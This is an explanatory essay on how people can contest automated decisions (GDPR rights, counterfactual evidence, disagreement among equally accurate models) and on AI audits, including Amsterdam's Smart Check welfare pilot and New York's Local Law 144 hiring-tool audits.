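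The GDPR gives people much of what they need. Article 15 lets them obtain a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, and Article 19 generally requires the controller to pass corrections on to everyone who received the data. The applicant whose file contains somebody else's default could use these rights to find the entry and have the credit bureau remove it and notify the bank.

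None of these articles requires the bank to reconsider the loan. For that, the applicant has to rely on the right to contest an automated decision or, for consumer credit, the right to a human review. The GDPR doesn't mention what-if access, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to an explanation could include it. The CJEU's ruling in C-203/22 gives their argument some support, because the judges suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result.

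The copy should include the values the model used. A Rotterdam welfare recipient who saw only a caseworker's original comment would not have known that the model received it as a 1. It can also be hard to prove an entry wrong when it involves judgement, such as whether a freelancer's income is "stable".

In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it mentioned that ratio. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank ask applicants to confirm their records. If it did so before deciding, many applicants would have nothing to contest.

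### Facts the model never received

A student accused of cheating may have early drafts and a version history that show how the essay developed. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. A fact e overrules a prediction if d(x) ≠ d(x, e), meaning that the epistemically correct decision changes once someone takes e into account. The broken leg in Meehl's cinema case is another example.

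Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the prediction is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Given a counterfactual showing that the prediction depended on his diet, he could work out which medical fact to bring up, but only if he knew a good deal about nutrition.

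Freiesleben and colleagues justify reversing decisions on such grounds by proving that basing perfect predictions on more facts does not increase the number of wrong decisions on average. If every error counts equally, this holds in general only for a cut-off of 50%. Suppose a bank approves people who have at least an 80% chance of repaying. In a group of 100 people where 81% repay, it approves everyone and makes 19 mistakes. A new fact then splits the group into two halves, with repayment rates of 83% and 79%. The bank now refuses the second half and makes an average of 8.5 wrong approvals and 39.5 wrong refusals, or 48 mistakes in all.

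The bank is still better off by its own standards. Its 80% cut-off implies that a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer. With errors weighted that way, the total cost falls from 76 to 73.5. More evidence therefore helps the decision maker meet its own priorities, but it can lead to more wrongful refusals.

Applicants usually already have the evidence that could overturn a decision. They need an official with the authority to consider it, and Article 22 of the GDPR gives them a right to state their view of many automated decisions. The official typically has no model that includes the new fact and so must judge how much it matters. Applicants will submit only what helps them, so the official may reasonably ask for the rest.

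### Equally good models that disagree

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, Calmon and Ustun defined predictive multiplicity as the existence of competing models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. They argued that telling people about such conflicts would help them challenge decisions.

Suppose a bank trains 200 models by the same method, varying only the random seed and the sample of past borrowers. All perform about equally well, but 140 would refuse a particular applicant and 60 would approve. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

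P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share approving, share refusing)

for a model drawn at random from such a set. If the applicant deserves approval, 70% of the models are wrong. If not, 30% are. Either way, the chance of drawing a model that is wrong about this applicant is at least 30%.

Disagreement among the models is better grounds for reviewing the decision than for reversing it. The 30% bound applies to the chance of error before anyone knows which model the bank has drawn. If refusal is correct, the model that refused the applicant made no mistake. The bound would also be the same if the bank had approved the loan, so it can't show whether refusal or approval is the mistake. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right either, because all 200 models may refuse an applicant whose file wrongly includes another person's default.

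Applicants can't train these models themselves because they don't have the data. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, show that providers can do so at modest cost. They measure disagreement with a "conflict ratio", the share of models on the minority side. On artificial data, 200 models trained on resampled records approximated the true ratios well. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 500 models disagreed about 48% of people, and an exhaustive set of more than two million disagreed about 52%. Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would be far more expensive.

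The result depends on which models count as equally good. In experiments on artificial and employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one, which had an accuracy of about 78%. Few banks would consider a model with 68% accuracy equally good. A stricter limit could reduce the number of people with conflicting predictions but not increase it, so whoever sets the limit helps decide which applicants have grounds to challenge a decision.

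Frohnapfel and colleagues want providers to give deployers a tool for measuring how much models conflict, and deployers to send cases where they conflict to a person. They base this on the AI Act's requirement to document accuracy for "specific persons". That is a generous reading, because the phrase continues "or groups of persons". They accept that their advice to deployers goes beyond current duties. Their proposal also leaves the measurement with the bank, while Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably entitles the applicant to it. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the bank to draw the models at random, without regard to the applicant's details, which would stop it from choosing models that agree.

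Disagreement between models doesn't always affect decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters. Someone who challenges a decision because models disagree therefore has a stronger case if the score largely determined the outcome.

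### Whether disagreement should favour the applicant

When similarly accurate models disagree about a prisoner's risk, a prison service could resolve the disagreement in the prisoner's favour. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to inform decisions on parole and prison conditions. They built several such models from data on more than 17,500 releases and tested a policy of giving each inmate the lowest risk level that any model assigned. They judged the policy effective against arbitrary predictions, and found that the models agreed far more often than they would in the worst case.

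The policy makes sense if a state that restricts someone's freedom should give that person the benefit of the doubt. But it can only lower the risk level that any one model would assign, so it may miss more people who go on to reoffend. An external audit had already found that RisCanvi missed many of them.

The number of models matters too. If each of 200 independent models had a 2% chance of approving a certain loan applicant, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A bank that gave a loan to anyone approved by at least one model would approve almost everybody if it trained enough models. A workable rule would have to set both the number of models and the share that must approve.

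Even then, favouring the applicant could be a mistake in lending. Suppose models disagree about 100 applicants, 60 of whom would repay. If the bank earns €1,000 from each loan repaid and loses €4,000 on each default, approving all of them costs it €100,000 and leaves 40 people with debts they can't pay.

Past records can sometimes settle a disagreement between two models. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, asks how anyone can justify denying someone parole when an equally good model supports the opposite decision. It proposes using the disagreement to find out which model is wrong. Suppose one model predicts that 40% of a group of borrowers will repay and another predicts 70%. If 65% of similar past borrowers repaid, the bank should correct the first model and look for the next disagreement. Repeating this brings the models' estimates closer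 together.

Small differences between estimates can matter near a cut-off, where 79% and 81% lead to opposite decisions. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) therefore focuses on the effects on decisions as well as the estimates. The bigger obstacle for a bank is that it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

When models disagree about a person, the decision shouldn't always go in that person's favour. The case for favouring them is strongest when a wrong decision would put them in prison or send investigators to their home. For loans, a human review seems more sensible, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) recommends the same for patients when clinical models disagree. When ten candidates compete for one job, an employer can't favour all of them. It could hold a lottery among the disputed candidates, although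 Singh and Castillo note that people often dislike random decisions.

### Who can build a case

In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in the United States that required personality tests. Every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal employment commission.

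The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses this case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) to argue that evidence alone isn't enough. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not know what a red score meant or why relying on it might be unlawful. Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes. She argues that this interest is strong enough to create a right when powerful institutions make decisions that people can't avoid.

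Such institutions owe people the general rule behind a decision, the reasons for that rule, and free expert help in using both. Vredenburgh cites an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly over the year. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people with irregular work could challenge false debts without needing a detailed explanation of their own case.

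Vredenburgh holds that most people can't use evidence without an explanation, while Freiesleben and colleagues hold that the usual explanations can't overturn a decision without further evidence. They also mean different things by "explanation". Vredenburgh means the reasons for a rule, which counterfactuals, LIME and anchors don't give. In Australia, people probably needed both an explanation and evidence. They learned from the published method what to look for, and records of their actual earnings would have proved the mistake.

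Huang and Grote disagree with Freiesleben and colleagues more directly. They think that if an employer's model would have offered a rejected applicant an interview had the applicant been white, that counterfactual alone is sufficient grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside, so their ranking doesn't include such evidence. Huang and Grote also require only enough evidence to trigger a review. The applicant who would have been approved for a slightly larger loan would probably meet that standard.

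The person still has to obtain the right counterfactual. A model that rejects a black woman might also reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten traits that each have one alternative, there are 1,023 combinations to check, and an employer could disclose only harmless ones. Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own queries with help from case workers. Queries would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information.

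A decision maker has little reason to provide any of this evidence. Disclosing conflicting models or a discriminatory counterfactual could lead to reversed decisions, lost trust and legal claims. Freiesleben and colleagues start from a case where both sides want the same thing, since a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Even an honest bank may not want to pay to search for the evidence, though, because wrongly refusing one good borrower costs it little.

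The cost is also an objection to a right to explanation. According to the research group MINT, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh responds to the cost objection by arguing that a general rule is much cheaper to provide than a personal account of each decision, and that the law already requires reasons in many areas. Free experts could reduce the cost further because they see many cases. An adviser who heard from dozens of applicants like Behm could spot a pattern that no applicant could have found alone.

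## Audits and the access they need

An auditor can look for patterns across thousands of decisions, but people use the word "audit" for very different checks. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes a software engineering standard that defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether a product or process conforms to regulations, standards, plans or similar requirements.

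Under this definition, an audit needs a criterion, evidence and an examiner who didn't do the work. To hold anyone to account, it also needs a report and possible consequences. Suppose a bank's engineer runs mlinspect and finds that a group's share of the data has fallen from 20% to 11.1%. This check is useful but isn't an audit. It could become part of one if the bank had already set a limit on such losses and someone outside the team repeated the count and reported it to managers who could stop the launch.

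### Audits by a company's own staff

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a procedure that a company's own auditors can follow before a product launch. They call it SMACTR, after the initials of its five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and likely harms, with as little testing as possible | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
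| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and start listing ways the system could fail | Map of the people involved, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the developers' records exist, and have missing ones written | Checklist, datasheets, model cards (short accounts of a model's intended use and performance) |
| Testing | Try inputs chosen to make the system fail, then rank the risks by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart |
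| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and decide what to do | Repair plan, full development history, summary report |

The paper follows two invented projects through these stages. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. During mapping, the auditors realise that it may fail people who have autism or come from cultures with different norms about smiling. The company could respond by training on more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The other project is a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where a missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family. After the audit, the company might cancel this project.

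Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that companies usually keep from outsiders, and they can act before anyone is harmed. But they report to their employer and measure the system against principles their employer chose. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and treat internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks. They also don't specify how equal a model's performance across groups must be. Because the paper's two example projects are hypothetical, it can't show how many failures the procedure would catch.

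### Questions about the data

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has written a more detailed guide for auditors. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (2021) covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under data it lists eight practices, each with questions to ask:

| Practice | What an auditor would want to know |
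|---|---|
| Sources | Where did the data come from, and who changed or labelled them? |
| Reliability | Are the data accurate and complete, and do they represent the people the system will serve? |
| Categorisation | How did the developers divide the data into training and test sets? |
| Variable selection | How did they decide whether to use sensitive variables? |
| Enhancement | Why did they fill in missing values or create artificial data, and on what assumptions? |
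| Dependency | Do data gathered during use go back into training? |
| Bias | Which biases did the agency find, and what did it do about them? |
| Security and privacy | Which risks did the agency assess, and did it correct the problems? |

For most practices, auditors collect and review documents and interview the people responsible. To judge reliability, they also examine samples of the training data and run their own statistics, so they don't have to rely on a datasheet.

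The GAO also tells auditors to ask whether the system works better, more cheaply and more fairly than the method it replaces. It advises agencies to write access to data, models and parameters into their vendor contracts. Without such a clause, an agency may be unable to answer even the first question in the table. Many of the questions require auditors to judge "to what extent" an agency has done something, but the framework doesn't specify what extent is enough.

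### What each kind of access reveals

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the company lets them see:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit invented applications and compare the answers | Faults on inputs nobody tried, and the causes of those found |
| Model internals | Study the calculation, search it for weak points and retrain it to see what changes | Where the data came from and whether the labels are right |
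| Training data and code | Count who is missing, trace labels to source documents and rerun the pipeline | Why people made these choices, and how staff use the score |
| Documents and staff | Learn the reasons for choices, the results of earlier tests and who approved them | Whether the account is true, unless the auditor can check it against the data and model |

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the first kind of access, called black-box access, isn't enough on its own. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the most advanced models had little other access.

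A model can have too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all. A model with only 30 yes-or-no inputs could receive more than a billion different applications. If a fault affects one applicant in 10,000, an auditor who submits 10,000 random applications still has a 37% chance of missing it. An auditor with access to a neural network's internals can calculate which changes to an input move the output most, and use that to guide the search for faults.

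The auditors' choice of queries also affects the result, and a company that knows the queries in advance can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors cannot use queries to distinguish a model from a filter that blocks some of its answers. Even when they find a fault, they learn little about its cause. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's 2024 theorems about checking explanations support giving auditors access to the model itself.

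Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying over the AI Act. It claimed that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always verify a system's performance better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little without the data and settings, but that is a reason to give auditors more access.

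Much of the paper's evidence comes from image and language models. A credit model with a few dozen inputs is easier to test thoroughly by querying it, but its auditors may have more trouble obtaining the true outcomes, as the journalists did in Rotterdam.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies object that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do much of their work without taking anything away. A company could run the auditors' programs on its own servers and return the results. It could give them a mock model and dataset for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. Auditors could also work at the company's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would add legal protection.

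Casper and colleagues argue that with these safeguards, the risk would be comparable to the one companies already accept from employees, who may leave to join a competitor. They acknowledge that some results could allow an auditor to reconstruct the model. Somebody would therefore have to settle disputes over individual requests, and if the company did so itself, it would control its own audit.

Cryptography may allow some checks without revealing the model. A company first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one model or dataset without disclosing the contents. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a particular score came from the committed model, or that a stated training procedure produced that model from the committed data. Such proofs take far more computation than the original calculation, which makes them hard to produce for large models.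 Like a hash, they can't establish that the data were true. They also don't show that the label was a sensible one to predict, or that the company uses the committed model for everyone, unless each decision comes with its own proof.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam gave outsiders unusual access to Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications that the city began designing in 2019. That year, the Dutch public learned that the national government, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city followed every piece of advice in the "Responsible AI playbook".

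Caseworkers normally decided which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In more than half of these investigations, the city found no evidence of wrongdoing. It wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening and flag fewer people, more accurately. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

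The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type whose calculation people can read. Its 15 inputs included a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which could act as a proxy for ethnicity. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an enforcement employee, who checked whether they needed investigating. A second employee would then investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

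Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. After the council's first meetings with the city, which began in autumn 2021, the city reduced the number of inputs and excluded age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

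### Choosing what to equalise

The city had to decide what it meant by fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
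| Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

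This choice is defensible, but it could leave a large inequality. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating. If the city had succeeded in wrongly flagging exactly 15% of all applicants in each group, the model would still have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating and 37% of the non-Dutch ones, because such applicants made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

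When the true rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy every measure of bias at once, but a poor model may still be able to improve on several of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in claiming that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another.

### Tests on past applications

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators then reviewed the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

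The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among cases that had been worth investigating, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. Among cases with nothing to investigate, they did the opposite. This weakened the connection between nationality and the label. On the past applications, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also appeared about 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

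Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting meant to correct for migration background widened the gap. The city didn't notice because it hadn't tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that such a correction might not help migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

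### The pilot and why the city ended it

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the official register had announced it for April to July. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding cases worth investigating. Both of its earlier biases had reversed, so it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

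The higher number of flags is easier to explain than the reversal. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data tends to score ordinary applicants too high, so the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the bias.

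Chance may have contributed to the difference between men and women. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a 22% relative difference, random variation alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. The caseworkers no longer did the first screening during the pilot, so the city also couldn't compare their bias with the model's on the same applications.

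Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model, although he couldn't say for certain that it didn't discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm showed enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

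Recommended practice gave the city the evidence that led it to stop after a short pilot, though it didn't produce a fair or effective model. Rotterdam used its model for years. The city's model was readable, used few inputs and had been successfully corrected on old data, but it still needed testing on new applicants. De Zwart draws a more basic lesson, that the city had used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". None of those tools gave the Participation Council the power to stop the project, so its objection had less effect than unfavourable statistics did.

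Ending the pilot also didn't make welfare screening fair. Amsterdam returned the work to caseworkers whose bias it had already measured, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The city's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* and last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. But the entry still includes the claims that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally, and it omits the pilot's results.

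Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving the journalists individual records, so they sent the city their tests. Officials ran these on the real data and returned the totals. Auditors elsewhere could copy this arrangement, but they would have to trust officials to report the totals honestly and to keep better records than Amsterdam did. When the city reran some of its work, it couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report.

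### What New York's bias audits measure

Amsterdam tested its model voluntarily. New York City's Local Law 144 requires private employers and city agencies to obtain an independent audit each year if they use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

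The audits compare how often a tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. For tools that score people, auditors count how many in each group score above the median.

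An employer may use the scores differently. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The audit would show a perfect ratio of 1, but an employer who interviewed only the top ten would interview no women. The law also doesn't require auditors to test whether the tool identifies good workers, or whether it disadvantages older or disabled candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) therefore avoids the law's term "bias audit" and calls these documents disparate impact audits.

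In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. About 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The other ratios are less reassuring than they look, because 83% of the audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected only 45 of 150 women and the ratio falls to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to about 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure reflects an extreme assumption, and it fell to 28% when they assumed that the people with missing data resembled the others.

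The origin of the data was also often doubtful. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many companies, even if little or none of it came from that employer. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. In one case, the test data were scores from a random number generator, which couldn't show anything about how the tool treats people. Readers could seldom tell when an employer had started using the tool, or for which jobs.

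### Compliance and enforcement

After more than a year of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. Under the city's rules, it is covered only if they rely on it alone, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule people. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or has no covered tool. Employers are not allowed to keep using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old, but only 13 of the 25 audit reports found for 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

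In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city hotline about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

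Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. According to them, the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better complaint handling and closer reviews, but declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up other ways of finding violations. That refusal is hard to defend, because rejected candidates rarely know enough about a tool to complain about it. The law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but they can't deter an employer that doesn't expect to be investigated.

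### Audit-washing

A weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades people that someone has checked a system properly. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing" and recommends asking who conducts an audit, what they examine, why and how. In New York, one vendor claimed that its audit had ensured that biases did not influence its screening software, although the public version of the audit apparently didn't report how many applicants were in each group.

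The German Marshall Fund distinguishes an audit, which uses outside standards, from an assessment, which measures a company against its own goals. By that definition, Raji and colleagues' procedure is closer to an assessment. Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period.

Independent auditors don't solve the problem if nobody has to act on their findings. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, in 2020, was severely critical of the company. Facebook promised to adopt more, but not all, of the proposals, and no outside body could require it to adopt them.

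Financial auditing is one model for making AI auditors more independent. American law restricts financial auditors' conflicts of interest and requires them to follow common standards. AI auditors could face similar rules, though a company that chooses and pays its auditor would still have some influence over the audit. A regulator could reduce that influence by assigning auditors and collecting the fee.

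Publication would make poor audits easier to spot. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit audits to a public archive in a standard, machine-readable format and to keep old versions online. In New York, some employers or auditors replaced an earlier audit with a new one at the same web address. Casper and colleagues say auditors should state what access they had and which methods they used. A clean result from 1,000 queries is much weaker evidence than one from an auditor who could inspect the training data.

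Common standards would help too, but a certificate is useful only if people understand what it covers. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which it develops or uses AI. The organisation must, for example, assess risks and effects on people, conduct internal audits and correct the problems it finds. Certification means that an outside body examined the management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. It doesn't mean that any particular model is accurate, fair or lawful, or that its training data are correct. Before relying on a certificate, a customer should check whether its scope includes the system they are buying.

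The most important remedy is a duty to act on audit findings. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue using the tool. A stronger law could give the employer a fixed period to repair the tool, justify the disparity with evidence, or stop using the tool. That would give employers more reason to claim that their tools aren't covered, so a regulator would need the power to inspect the tools and decide whether the law applies.
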